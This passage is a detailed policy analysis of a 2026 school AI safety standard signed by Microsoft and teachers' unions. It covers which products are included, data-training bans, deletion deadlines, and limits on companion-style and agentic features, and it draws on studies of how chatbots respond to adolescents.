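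Most of the doubtful cases involve a school feature inside a general product. The definition covers "services or features", while the exclusion refers to "products". The sensible interpretation is that Teach is covered but the app around it is not. A teacher would find that boundary hard to notice. If she drafts a quiz in Teach, opens it in Word and asks Copilot to shorten it, the quiz should remain Covered Data because she generated it with a covered feature. Anything new she types into Copilot in Word probably is not Covered Data.

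Copilot Chat is the most important of the products that may not be covered, because so many people in schools use it. Microsoft has said that its users include "millions of educators, staff, and students ages 13 and older", and has added it to apps such as Outlook and PowerPoint. The company markets it to schools, suggesting, for example, that school leaders use it to monitor achievement and oversee staff development. But it's also a general office assistant, and the definition requires that a product be designed and marketed "primarily" for education. If Microsoft agrees that this excludes Copilot Chat, a 14-year-old who asks it for help with an essay has fewer contractual protections than one who asks Study and Learn.

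Addendum A of the signed text has a space for the name and version of each product, but it is blank in the published copy. Microsoft and the Academy had 90 days, until 6 December 2026, to complete it. Even a completed form would cover only the products that the Academy itself uses. Another addendum makes the coverage less clear by citing security certificates for Microsoft 365, a general suite. The most likely explanation is that the school tools run on the same systems, not that Microsoft meant to include the whole suite.

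Microsoft published "Understanding AI for Schools", a guide for schools and parents, on 2 December. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools* described it as a plain-language explanation of the company's AI tools and the controls educators have over them. The guide covers Microsoft's "education-focused" AI products, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026). THE Journal also reported that a district can restrict students in Copilot Chat to Study and Learn, which blocks "general-purpose Copilot features", including those of Copilot Chat in Microsoft's Edge browser.

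That setting separates education tools from general ones in much the same way as the Standard does. It suggests that Microsoft sees Study and Learn as an education product and the rest of Copilot Chat as a general one, though an administrative setting is not a legal classification. If Study and Learn is covered, a district can keep its students' use of Copilot Chat within the Standard by turning on the restriction, but this doesn't help teachers who use the general version.

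### The dispute over general-purpose tools

In October, Renae Cassimeda objected to the exclusion in the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026). Cassimeda argued that the definitions exclude Microsoft 365, Copilot, Teams and Azure, "the products schools use every day". The site is a Trotskyist publication hostile to the AFT's leadership in general, but this criticism is based on the text and is largely correct.

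The objection goes too far in treating "Copilot" and "Microsoft 365" as single products. Teach is inside the Microsoft 365 Copilot app and is probably covered. Much of Microsoft 365 is not generative AI, and nobody would expect an AI agreement to govern a spreadsheet. The objection is strongest for general software that contains generative AI, because a pupil's essay is equally sensitive whether the AI that comments on it is in Study and Learn or in Word.

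The public announcements did not make this distinction clear. The AFT said the agreement "ensures that tech companies cannot use student data to train AI". In its fact sheet, Microsoft promises clear information about "our AI products" and lists the ten protections without mentioning the exclusion, though it refers readers to the full agreement. A parent who read only these announcements could reasonably conclude that the Standard covers every Microsoft AI tool in the school.

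Neither Microsoft nor the AFT appears to have answered the objection publicly. The best available defence of the exclusion is that Microsoft's ordinary terms, including their narrower limit on AI training, still cover general products, and that FERPA and state law also apply to student records in Word. A pupil's essay in Word therefore keeps some protection, but under older, looser terms that lack the Standard's fixed 72-hour limit for breach notices, its rights over memory files and its ban on companion features.

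A district might argue that the training ban applies more widely than the exclusion of general software suggests. The definition of Student Data covers "any information" directly related to an identifiable student and isn't limited to what the student enters into a covered product. Under a literal reading, a list of grades in Excel is Student Data and therefore Covered Data, so it can't be used for training. The Standard's guiding principle, to protect students when in doubt, would support this reading. But a court would probably prefer the narrower interpretation, because the ten principles bind the company "across every AI Provider Educational Product", and excluding general software would achieve little if the ban still applied to student data in that software.

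Districts can avoid arguing over which products are covered by naming them in their own agreements. A district could ask Microsoft to confirm in writing that Teach, Study and Learn, and the AI features of Teams for Education are covered, and to extend the same terms to Copilot Chat. Microsoft has promised to offer the Standard's protections only for covered products, so it could refuse to include Copilot Chat. The district would then know which tools to switch off for students.

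## The September 2026 text: what a company may do with the data

A company may use Covered Data to run the product the district has licensed, to protect users and the product from harm, and for very little else. The first three principles set those limits. The ninth and tenth deal mainly with what happens when a district leaves.

Suppose in November 2026 a 14-year-old pastes an essay about her parents' separation into Study and Learn, Microsoft's study tool, and asks for feedback. One line of the essay suggests she has thought about hurting herself. Suppose also that her district has added the Standard to its agreement with Microsoft and that Study and Learn is a covered product, which it probably is. The essay, her prompt and the tool's feedback are then all Student Data.

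### The training ban

Under the text that the National Academy for AI Instruction published, Microsoft may not use any of this material to "train, fine-tune, update, benchmark, or otherwise improve any AI model". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and benchmarking means measuring how well a model performs. Including benchmarking makes the ban wider than a promise not to train. Microsoft could not keep the girl's essay and a thousand others to compare a new model's feedback with the old one's, even though the test would not train either model.

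The definition of training is also broad, covering any use of data that alters a model's "weights, parameters, or behaviors". (Weights are the numbers inside a model that change as it learns.) If an engineer reads hundreds of student chats and then rewrites the standing instructions that the tool receives before every conversation, the weights stay the same but the tool's behaviour changes, so the ban should apply. Taken literally, the word "behaviors" would also stop a tool from remembering that the girl likes short comments. That can't be the intention, because the Standard has separate rules that permit memory.

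The ban on training also covers de-identified, aggregated and transformed data, so a company may not train on a student's essay even after removing the student's name. Microsoft could not, for instance, count the most common grammar mistakes in 10,000 anonymous essays and train a grammar checker on the results. The clause reads, "De-identification is not a loophole," but it makes an exception for Telemetry Data.

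The ban also covers synthetic data made from real student work. Synthetic data is generated material that imitates real examples, and AI companies use it for training. The Standard allows it only if it was not created from, seeded with or tuned on Covered Data, and if nobody could reasonably work back from it to the original. Microsoft may therefore ask a model to invent 10,000 ninth-grade essays and train on those, but it may not show the model this girl's essay and ask for 50 variations. An outsider would struggle to tell from the finished essays whether a company had complied, so enforcement would depend on the company's records of how it made them.

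The ban applies "retroactively", so a company may not train on school data that it collected before signing. If the girl had used the tool in 2025, the company could not train on her essays from that year either. However, the clause does not require a company to withdraw or retrain a model already trained on such data. Microsoft's earlier terms kept customer data out of its large generative models, so for Microsoft this gap matters mainly for any smaller or more specialised models that it improved with school data.

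The ban also applies to subsidiaries, subcontractors and partners. The one exception is another company's AI model that the district's users add themselves and Microsoft does not supply. The district would need a separate promise from that company.

### The safety exception

The line about self-harm introduces the one exception to the training ban. A company may use Covered Data for safety and security only if it meets every condition below.

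| Condition | Applied to the essay |
|---|---|
| The use is reasonably necessary to detect, prevent, investigate or deal with harm to users or threats to the product's security | Microsoft may scan the essay for signs of self-harm |
| The company uses the data for that purpose alone | It may not use the result to personalise her feedback, build a profile of her or advertise |
| It processes the minimum necessary | If one paragraph is enough to check the warning, it should not copy her whole chat history |
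| It keeps the data only as long as the safety purpose or the law requires | It must then delete or de-identify the paragraph |
| It has records for review and audit | It must be able to show why it used the paragraph, how long it kept it and how it protected it |
| It does not use the data for general model improvement | The paragraph may help to improve a self-harm detector, but not the tool's writing advice |

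Besides self-harm, the clause lists child sexual abuse material, grooming, threats of violence, bullying, malicious activity, security incidents, vulnerabilities and unauthorised access. It also bars "behavioral inference", but a self-harm detector works by inferring something about a pupil's state of mind. The sensible reading is that a company may make that inference to protect the pupil but may not infer other things, such as how easily she gives up on homework.

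The exception does allow some training on student data. A company may use Covered Data to evaluate or improve a safety classifier, meaning a model that sorts text into categories such as "possible self-harm" and "no concern". A good reason to allow this is that a 12-year-old may not describe distress as an adult would, and a classifier trained only on adult writing could miss it. But the most useful writing for this purpose is also what a pupil would least want anyone to keep. A district could argue that real essays are not "reasonably necessary" where invented examples work as well, so the company should use invented ones there.

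The exception is less clear about whether a company may train the chatbot itself. The clause bars improving a general-purpose or generative model, "except to the limited extent" that the company is improving a specific safety classifier, safeguard or function. Under the clause, a safety function can also be part of a larger model. Together, these provisions could let Microsoft fine-tune the model behind Study and Learn on real conversations about self-harm, so that it responds to them better.

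A stricter reading is more likely to be right. The clause requires a narrow interpretation, and it provides for an annual statement that no improvement derived from Covered Data has moved from safety systems into any other model or product. Microsoft could hardly sign that statement if it had put the essays into a model that also runs its other software. Still, limiting the permission to separate classifiers would have avoided the doubt.

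The company must demonstrate that it met each condition. This helps districts considerably, because in an ordinary contract dispute the party alleging a breach has to prove it, which is hard when the evidence is on the other party's computers. The rule also reduces the damage from a badly drafted sentence requiring the company to "maintain" records "upon request". Read literally, that sentence lets a company wait for a request before keeping any records, but the company would then have no records to show that it had met the conditions earlier.

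The company owes the annual statement only to the Academy, and only on request, even though the heading reads "Annual Confirmation Required". In it, a senior officer confirms in plain language that the company did not train on Covered Data outside the exception in the previous twelve months, and that its safety systems are separate from its other products. The Academy's yearly checklist includes receiving and reviewing the statement, so the Academy presumably intends to ask for it. A district that wants a statement addressed to it should write that into its agreement. The statement gives a named executive a reason to check that it is true, but it is not an audit.

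Microsoft had already updated its terms on responsible AI use in May to cover automated classifiers, according to its *Summary of Changes* (2026), a log of revisions to its licensing terms. The exception therefore probably let Microsoft keep running its existing safety systems, though under tighter limits on what else it could do with the results.

### Data minimisation and the claim that students "can never be tracked"

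Principle 2 allows a company to collect, process or store only what is "strictly necessary" to deliver the product. For Study and Learn, this includes the essay and the girl's login. It may also include her school, class, teacher, device or rough location, but only if the product needs them. The weakness is that the company designs the product, and so has a large say in what data the product needs.

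The principle also prohibits particular practices:

- precise or continuous location tracking
- behavioural tracking, keystroke logging and continuous passive monitoring of attention
- long-term profiling of students or educators
- collecting biometric data of any kind, including facial recognition, voiceprints, gaze tracking and the inference of emotions
- collecting more than the immediate session, administrative controls or oversight require

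A district can lift any of these bans by giving "explicit written approval". Location tracking is also allowed for a documented safety or operational need. The clause does not require the district to consult families first, give reasons or set an end date, although laws may. For example, a district worried about cheating might approve keystroke logging because it shows whether a pupil typed an essay or pasted it in. Microsoft could then record every key the pupil pressed and still comply with the Standard.

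The AFT's announcement that "students can never be tracked" is therefore wrong. By default, a company may not track students in the listed ways, which is a substantial protection, but the district can agree to such tracking on their behalf. The safety exception also allows automated scanning of what students write. Learning Zone lets teachers watch students' activity live, which is tracking in the everyday sense, though a company would call it oversight, and the principle allows oversight.

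Microsoft's fact sheet is closer to the text, describing tracking, profiling, biometrics and memory as features that "require limits and review". Engadget's *Microsoft strikes deal with national teachers union to not use school data* nevertheless repeated the stronger claim, reporting that the standards "ban Microsoft from tracking students".

In February 2026, Austria's data protection authority had already ordered Microsoft to stop tracking school children, PPC Land reported. The authority was applying European law. An American district would have to rely on Principle 2 instead, and it could weaken that protection by signing an approval too readily.

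The published text also shows how hard it may be to define what is strictly necessary. Addendum A has a space for listing the operational data a product needs for its authorised uses. In its entry, Microsoft says only that the data depends on which services the customer chooses, how it configures them and how people use them. This is true of most cloud software, but the entry doesn't name any data that Study and Learn or any other school tool requires. A district could ask for an itemised list in its own agreement.

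### Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress

Addendum C exempts Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, Microsoft's two tools for practising public speaking, from Principle 2's prohibitions. Microsoft says this is because the student starts the activity and the tools process only the data they need for coaching, feedback or "progress insights", not for monitoring or profiling.

Some exemption makes sense. A tool must analyse a student's voice to comment on how she speaks, and a lawyer might call the voice data biometric. A tool that reports her progress must also compare her performances over time, which starts to resemble a long-term profile. These reasons are guesses, because the addendum does not identify which bans the tools would otherwise breach.

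The exemption is broader than the explanation requires. It lifts the whole list, including the bans on location tracking and keystroke logging, which have no obvious connection with public speaking. Read literally, it also lifts the contractual duties on parental consent for children under 13 and on switching off memory, which are in the same list. COPPA and the rest of the Standard would still apply. Microsoft could not train a speech model on the girl's recordings and could collect only what was strictly necessary.

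A district does not have to approve these practices in writing for the two tools, though it would for any other tool. Its protection is the addendum's description of what the tools do with the data, which Microsoft wrote as a statement of fact, not as a promise. A district that wants to use the tools could ask Microsoft to make that description a promise and to limit the exemption to voice analysis and progress records.

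### New features and children under 13

A company must complete a privacy impact assessment before it activates a new feature or data practice that is likely to increase the risk to students' privacy or safety. The assessment is a written review of what data the feature uses and what could go wrong. It is required for biometrics, profiling, new categories of data, new purposes for existing data, significant changes to data retention, and features that act for the user. For example, Microsoft would have to complete one before letting Study and Learn compare the girl's essays across three school years.

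The company carries out the assessment "in accordance with its standard practices", so the Standard does not prescribe a method or require an outside reviewer. A bad result does not automatically stop the feature. The company shares the relevant documents only on request and under confidentiality terms. Sparks summarised the text as requiring "additional review" of higher-risk tools, which is accurate, though the company does the review itself. The assessment will be most useful to a district that asks for it before switching a feature on.

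At 14, the girl is too old for COPPA. For pupils under 13, the district must obtain any parental consent the law requires, because Microsoft acts as a processor. Microsoft must provide a way to record which pupils have consent. If three families in a fourth-grade class don't reply, the teacher will need another activity for those children. The record-keeping tool is new, but Microsoft's standard addendum already left parental consent to the customer, on the ground that Microsoft may have little or no contact information for families.

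### Ownership, sale and sharing

Microsoft has no claim to the essay because Principle 3 makes the district and its students the only owners of the data. The principle does not specify how the district and the girl share ownership, which would matter if the district wanted to publish the essay.

The AFT announced that "educators, parents and students" could be confident that data "remains theirs", but the ownership clause names neither educators nor parents as owners. A teacher's lesson plan is Covered Data, so as worded, the clause gives it to the district and its students. The clause was probably meant only to keep companies from claiming such work, and a teacher's labour contract or copyright law may give her rights against the district. The omission is still surprising, because the union had called in May for protecting teachers' intellectual property.

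A company may not sell, license, share or transfer Covered Data, except to provide the service, comply with the law or ensure the safety of minors. It may not use the data for advertising, research or product development. Microsoft could pass the essay to a subcontractor that runs part of Study and Learn, but not to a company that sells tutoring to the children of separated parents.

Under the exceptions, the essay could still reach people the girl did not expect to read it. A court order could compel Microsoft to hand it over. The Standard leaves in place the safeguards in the company's ordinary terms, under which Microsoft will try to redirect the police to the customer and, unless the law forbids it, notify the customer of a demand it has to obey. The exception for the safety of minors could cover a report to the emergency services about the essay's line on self-harm. Principle 3 does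 not require the company to tell the district or the girl's parents about such a report.

### Memory files and services that keep nothing

If Study and Learn saves a note that the girl is writing about a separation, so that it can refer to the subject next week, that note is a memory file. The Standard gives her the right to see in plain language what the tool has saved, to delete it permanently, and to use the tool with memory switched off. Younger pupils exercise these rights through a parent or guardian, who goes through the district. The company may not make memory a condition of using the service, and may use a memory file only to serve that user.

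These are among the most concrete rights in the agreement because a pupil can exercise them without a lawyer. But they have no deadline of their own. The Standard's time limit for deletion starts when the district initiates the deletion, so it is unclear how quickly a company must act when a pupil presses "delete" herself.

Districts also get controls for disabling memory. Under Principle 2, a district "must" disable any persistent memory not covered by its own retention and deletion policies or equivalent controls. But Principle 5 provides that nothing in the Standard imposes an obligation on a district or requires it to change its settings, so the "must" is probably only advice. If nobody at the district checks the settings, the company could leave memory on.

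Some services avoid the problem through zero data retention, which means the company does not keep or log prompts and responses beyond the session needed to deliver the service. The Standard gives a version of OpenAI's programming interface as an example. This protects the essay well, because no copy remains for anyone to leak, sell or train on. But if the tool had answered the line about self-harm badly, her parents would want to know exactly what it wrote, and the company could not tell them.

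The Standard therefore makes the Academy responsible for keeping its own records when it uses such a service, and requires it to acknowledge this in writing. A district should make the same decision before it turns the setting on. The Academy says it prefers to delete prompts and outputs at the end of each session unless it has chosen a longer period for a specific educational purpose. Districts are free to choose their own retention settings.

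### Deletion: July 2027 or January 2028?

Suppose the district kept the chats, and on 15 January 2027 it asks Microsoft to delete the essay. The company must permanently remove it from active systems, the ones that run the live service, within 180 days. That makes the deadline 14 July 2027, unless the district's own retention policy, a legal hold or the law requires a copy. (A legal hold is an instruction to preserve evidence for a lawsuit or investigation.)

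A separate sentence requires the company to delete backup copies, or make them commercially unrecoverable, under "documented service-specific purge cycles, not to exceed 180 days". It does not specify when the 180 days begin. The table assumes that the company takes all the time allowed.

| Event | If the backup limit runs from the request | If it runs from deletion in active systems |
|---|---|---|
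| District requests deletion | 15 January 2027 | 15 January 2027 |
| Active copies gone by | 14 July 2027 | 14 July 2027 |
| Backup copies gone by | 14 July 2027 | 10 January 2028 |

The later date fits the way backups work. Each new backup may copy the essay while it is in the live system, so it makes sense for the purge cycle to start after the live copy is deleted. The wording also ties the 180 days to the purge cycle rather than to the district's request. The earlier date has support too. Principle 10 refers to "a maximum retention period" in Principle 3, which suggests a single limit, and the Standard's guiding principle is to protect the student when in doubt. A court could accept either reading. A district can avoid the dispute by writing one final date into its agreement and asking for the written confirmation of deletion that the company must give on request.

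A company may keep data past even the later date for as long as it reasonably needs it for evidence, legal compliance or safety. If Microsoft flagged the line about self-harm, it might keep that paragraph, the most sensitive part of the essay, after deleting the rest. Deleting the essay from Study and Learn also doesn't delete a copy the girl saved in Word, which the Standard doesn't cover.

Six months is a long time for a company to take to delete a file at a district's request. The limit appears to match the 180 days that Microsoft already allowed itself after a subscription ended, whereas Anthropic's earlier school terms generally allowed 30 days.

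### Storage, export and what outlasts the contract

A company must maintain Covered Data "solely within the European Union or North America", and the district must be able to find out which region holds it. The Academy's checklist applies this limit to both storage and processing. The clause would therefore allow the essay to be stored in Ireland or Canada. A district whose state or school board requires storage in the United States would have to negotiate that separately.

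The district can export its data at any time, free of charge, in standard formats such as JSON, CSV or PDF. JSON and CSV are plain text that other software can easily read. A PDF is fine for a parent who wants to read one essay, but several thousand chats in PDF would be hard to move to a new product. Principle 9 requires "reasonably usable" formats, so the district could argue against such an export. If a company leaves out a category of data, it must identify and justify the omission.

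When the Standard ends for any reason, the company must give the district at least 30 days to export its data before deleting it. The company may not create technical or contractual barriers that make switching materially harder or more expensive, which could give a district grounds to challenge an unreasonable exit fee. The Standard does not require competitors to build products that can import Study and Learn's chats, so the data may lose much of its usefulness when a district switches, even if the district owns all of it.

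Several duties continue after the contract ends:

| Duty | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Not to train on Covered Data | Permanently |
| Not to sell or share Covered Data | Permanently |
| To delete Covered Data when the district asks | Two years, or until the company holds none, whichever is later |

The duty to report breaches also survives, for a period that two clauses define differently. Although the company has to delete the data, the permanent training ban matters for whatever remains, such as a paragraph in a safety file, a backup awaiting deletion or a dataset derived from the essay. If Microsoft left the Standard in 2028, it still could not train on the essays this district's students wrote in 2026.

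### What the data rules add to the earlier terms

Microsoft's fact sheet describes the commitments in the Standard as principles that the company "has long championed". This is accurate for ownership and advertising, but overall the Standard adds more to Microsoft's existing terms than the fact sheet suggests. The comparison below uses the April 2025 edition of Microsoft's data protection addendum and the training clause in its Product Terms.

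| Subject | Microsoft's earlier terms | Effect of the Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The customer keeps all rights in its data | Repeats them, and names students as owners too |
| Advertising | None, except on the customer's instructions | Removes the exception |
| Sale | Strict limits on disclosure, with an express sale ban for data under California's privacy law | Makes the express ban general |
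| Training | None for generative foundation models, except on the customer's instructions | Extends the ban to every AI model and to benchmarking, and adds the safety exception |
| Product improvement | Allowed as part of providing the service | Bans it for Covered Data but allows it for telemetry |
| Biometrics | The customer handles notice and consent | Bans collection unless the district approves it in writing, with the Speaker Coach exemption |
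| Deletion | The customer can delete at any time, and Microsoft deletes what remains within 180 days of the subscription's end | Adds a deadline for requests during the contract, and a limit for backups |
| Location | Processing in any country where Microsoft or its subcontractors operate, with some storage commitments | Limits it to North America and the European Union |

The requirement for written approval is a bigger change than it looks, because Microsoft's earlier ban on profiling also had an exception for the customer's "documented instructions", and the addendum counts the customer's use and configuration of a product as instructions. An administrator could therefore have authorised profiling unknowingly by switching on a feature. "Explicit written approval" should require someone at the district to decide knowingly.

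The Standard also narrows how Microsoft may use customer data for its own business. The earlier addendum let the company calculate statistics from that data, without looking at the content, for purposes such as product strategy and employees' commissions. Under Principle 3, Microsoft may use Covered Data only to deliver the contracted service. The company would now have to rely on telemetry for most of those statistics, or show that a particular calculation, such as one for a bill, was part of the service.

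The September text adds less to Anthropic's earlier K-12 terms, which already banned training on student data, selling it or using it for targeted advertising, and left ownership with the customer. It would mainly add bans on using school data for benchmarking or to make synthetic data, rights over memory files, and explicit protection for de-identified data, which Anthropic's definition of student data left out.

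The published summary of the data terms in Anthropic's November agreement mostly repeats the company's existing promises. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026), which relies on the AFT's information, reports that Anthropic may use student data only for authorised educational purposes, and may never sell it or use it for targeted advertising. Schools control how long Anthropic keeps the data and when the company deletes it. The ban on targeted advertising is narrower than the September text's ban on all advertising, although the difference may only be in the summary's wording.

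Microsoft has not added the new rules to the terms that every customer receives, so the girl's essay would still be under the older terms if her district had not asked for the Standard. The company published a new edition of its data protection addendum in November 2026, but its log of changes to the Product Terms has no entry up to 15 November that mentions the Standard.

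## The September 2026 text: limits on what AI tools do with students

The Standard's data rules alone would not stop a company from selling schools a chatbot that befriends 12-year-olds, or software that puts pupils in the wrong reading group. Principle 4 deals with most of these risks. Principles 7 and 8 add duties towards families and requirements on fairness, and Principle 9 covers features added after a district has signed. The ban on AI companions is fairly strong, but several of the other rules are weaker than the announcements suggested.

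### Human oversight

Principle 4 of the text that the National Academy for AI Instruction published bars covered products from making decisions for educators and students "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval". A company can comply by making review possible, even if nobody carries it out.

Suppose a reading tool sorts 28 pupils into three groups overnight and gives the teacher a page showing the new groups, the reasons for each move and a button for changing them. If she never opens the page, the pupils stay in the groups the software chose, and the company has probably complied. The company probably would not have complied if the tool hid its reasons or locked the groups until the end of term, because her review would hardly be "meaningful".

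Gioino reported that companies "cannot let AI make decisions without a human reviewing them", which overstates the requirement. The AFT announced that AI "cannot make decisions without human oversight", which is defensible only if the chance to review counts as oversight. Microsoft wrote in its fact sheet that "high-risk decisions require human review", but Principle 4 has no separate category of high-risk decisions.

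The practical argument for the weaker wording is that a tutoring program chooses the next exercise dozens of times in a lesson, and no teacher could approve each choice. But that doesn't justify the same rule for a decision that affects a pupil for months. A district could write a stricter rule into its own agreement, for example that no change to a pupil's grade, group or course takes effect until a staff member approves it.

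### The uses that the Academy will teach educators to avoid

Principle 4 also has a list of prohibited uses, with "no exceptions". Educators may not use AI to:

- grade work without human review
- make or recommend disciplinary decisions from an analysis of someone's behaviour
- make automated placement decisions, including course selection, ability grouping and special education referrals
- assess the emotional or psychological state of students or educators
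- monitor students or educators to predict their behaviour

The Academy promises to "instruct" educators not to do these things as part of its training. The rules look like the strictest in the Standard, but they place no duties on the provider. Microsoft may still offer a tool that sorts pupils into reading groups, while the Academy tells teachers not to let software make that decision. A teacher who never attends an Academy session may not hear of the list, and the Standard does not require her district to adopt it.

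Many teachers already use AI for grading, one of the tasks on the list. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) surveyed 806 teachers for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, and reported in *Hand in Hand* that 45% used AI grading tools in the 2024–25 school year. That figure doesn't separate teachers who checked the grades from those who didn't, so it doesn't show how many would have broken the rule.

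Cassimeda argued on the World Socialist Web Site that these prohibitions "impose nothing on Microsoft". This is true of the list itself, but other clauses restrict Microsoft on some of the same matters. It must allow human review of automated grades, and Principle 2 bars it from tracking behaviour or inferring emotions without the district's written approval. Cassimeda also concluded that the union had agreed to police its own members. That overstates the clause, which provides for training and sets no penalty for teachers who ignore it.

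### Companion features

Under Principle 4, a provider may not give anyone at a district "companion-style or relationship-oriented features" designed to foster emotional attachment or dependency, simulate friendship or encourage people to disclose sensitive information. It also may not offer such features to keep students engaged longer than the learning task requires. The ban has no age limit and protects teachers too, so it goes further than the AFT's demand in May, which covered only students up to about age 16. Principle 4 has no procedure for a district to approve exceptions, though a district can approve most of the tracking that Principle 2 prohibits.

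The words "designed to" leave room for argument. A study tool would clearly break the rule if it greeted a pupil as its best friend and asked her to come back tonight, but not if it responded to an essay about her parents' separation with "that sounds hard". In less clear cases, a company could argue that it chose a warm tone to encourage learning, and most of the evidence about its reasons would be in its own files.

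An experiment in *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) suggests that tone matters a good deal. In it, 284 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15, read two short conversations in which a chatbot helped a student whose ideas for a group project had been ignored by classmates. In the "relational" version, the chatbot said "I care" and promised to always be there to listen. In the "transparent" version, it gave similar advice in a more neutral tone and pointed out that AI has no feelings. The children then rated both chatbots from 1 to 5.

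| Average rating by the children | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Likeness to a human | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues describe the two styles as similarly helpful, though the relational one also had a higher average for helpfulness. More children preferred the relational chatbot than the transparent one. Those who preferred the relational chatbot had more stress and anxiety, and worse relationships with family and friends, than those who preferred the transparent one or liked both.

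The children read about 175 words of each conversation and never talked to either chatbot, so the experiment can't show that a warm tone makes anyone dependent. But it shows that a few phrases can make a chatbot seem closer and more trustworthy, and that those phrases appeal most to children who are already struggling. A product can have this effect without being marketed as a companion. A district checking for companion features should read a sample of the tool's replies as well as the product description.

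The risk is more serious when a teenager is in crisis. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. A researcher posed as an adolescent in three situations, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug or alcohol use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

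| Share of conversations | Companion chatbots | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate response | 22.2% | 83.3% |
| Recognised the need for more urgent care | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11.1% | 73.3% |

The gap is large enough to support keeping companion chatbots out of schools, even though the sample of chatbots was small and the teenagers were fictional. But the general assistants gave no referral in about a quarter of the conversations, so a study tool that isn't a companion may still be unsafe for a pupil in crisis. The tests also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced many of their models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would respond.

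Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports on a March survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. Among those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of that group sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Lonelier children were more likely to use AI this way, but the survey can't establish whether loneliness leads to this use or results from it.

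Of the students in the Laird survey who talked to AI for personal reasons, 31% did so using a device or software from their school, according to Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025). The companion ban, like the rest of the Standard, does not cover consumer apps that students open on school laptops. It also does not stop students from confiding in an ordinary homework tool.

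### Self-harm and other high-risk content

The clause on high-risk content is more relevant to those pupils. It requires a provider to "evaluate risk mitigations" for content on self-harm, suicide, sex, abuse, violence and other dangerous subjects likely to come up in school. The evaluation must include crisis-level protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence.

Principle 4 requires the company to evaluate its safeguards, but it sets no pass mark and does not require the company to publish the results. If a 14-year-old writes about hurting herself in Study and Learn, Microsoft must already have assessed how its safeguards handle such messages. The clause does not specify whether the tool should give her a crisis line number or whether a school counsellor should be told.

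The Academy's checklist requires the Academy to review a product's crisis protocols before using it and again each year. A district could ask for the same protocols, and its staff could type a few worrying messages into a test account to see how the product responds. The district would also have to decide who receives any alerts at night and on weekends, because the provider can't make that decision for it.

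### False content and warnings

A provider may not intentionally design or keep running a system that generates content the provider "knows is materially false or misleading". An ordinary mistake does not break this rule, as long as the provider has reasonable safeguards and corrects significant problems once it learns of them.

A company does not break the rule if its history tool gives one pupil the wrong year for the end of the Civil War, but it probably does if 50 teachers report that the tool keeps giving the same wrong year and the company doesn't fix it for months. Because a violation depends on what the company knows, a district should report serious errors in writing. Read literally, the rule might also cover a spot-the-mistake exercise that contains false statements on purpose, though the exercise doesn't mislead a pupil who knows that some of the statements are false.

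Products must also carry age-appropriate warnings that AI can be wrong. Children seem to need them, since only 35% of those in the Common Sense Media survey knew that AI can't tell true statements from false ones. A separate clause requires a clear sign that the user is dealing with AI, but one notice at the start of a session is enough if the user stays in a clearly labelled AI product. The transparent chatbot in the experiment by Kim and colleagues disclosed much more, mentioning its lack of feelings during the conversation.

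For adults who want more detail, the provider must publish a plain-language account of how its products generate outputs, what data the models were trained on, and how the products are known to fail. It must update this account when a product changes substantially. A teacher could use it to check whether an AI maths tutor has known problems with geometry diagrams.

### Grade and age settings

Districts must be able to switch covered products on or off by grade, age and use, and to apply tighter settings to children under 13. A district could allow Study and Learn from ninth grade up and block it in lower grades, or let fourth graders use a reading tool but not open-ended chat.

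The company supplies the switches, and the district keeps the age records and makes the decisions. The Standard sets no minimum age for using AI. In May the AFT called for keeping student-facing AI out of elementary school, but a district that adopts the Standard can still give first graders a covered chatbot if it obtains any parental consent the law requires.

### When an AI tool emails a teacher

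An agentic feature acts for the user instead of only producing text or images. Suppose a 15-year-old asks a study tool to tell her history teacher that she needs two more days for an essay. The rules on agentic features apply if the tool sends the message, but not if it only drafts one for her to send.

The district must be able to disable such a feature for students. The feature must also be off by default if it is "externally consequential" and acts outside the boundary of the provider's systems. The Standard defines neither phrase. An email asking for an extension has consequences, so whether the feature is off by default probably depends on whether the email leaves the provider's systems.

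| What a Microsoft tool does | Off by default for students? |
|---|---|
| Drafts the email for the student to send | No, because it takes no action |
| Sends it to a teacher whose school uses Google's email | Yes |
| Sends it to a teacher whose school uses Microsoft's email | Unclear, because the message may never leave Microsoft's systems |
| Flags a message about self-harm for a member of staff to review | No, as long as it takes no outside action without human review or controls the district has approved |

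A student's protection could depend on which company runs her teacher's email, which would be strange, but a later sentence in the clause may prevent this. It allows "any such capability" only with the district's explicit approval, limited permissions, appropriate human oversight and complete audit logging. If "any such capability" means every agentic feature, the email tool must stay off until the district approves it, whichever inbox it writes to. But the phrase could also refer only to the external features. The Standard's guiding principle of protecting the student when in doubt supports the broader reading, but a district would do better to require in its own agreement that all agentic features start switched off for students.

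Only an authorised district administrator can turn on an external feature. Students can't, and neither can teachers without that authority. The administrator should also limit what the feature may do. For example, permission to email a student's own teachers should not let the tool email the whole school or submit the student's essay. "Appropriate human oversight" might mean that the student has to confirm each message before the tool sends it.

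Principle 4 requires "complete" logs but doesn't list what they must contain. For this email, a complete log would presumably record the student's account, her request, the message, the recipient, the time and the permission the tool relied on. If the teacher never saw the email and marked the essay late, the log could show whether the tool sent the email. Under the technical addendum, logs of access to Covered Data must be kept for at least 180 days, so a record from September could be gone by spring.

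### What families receive

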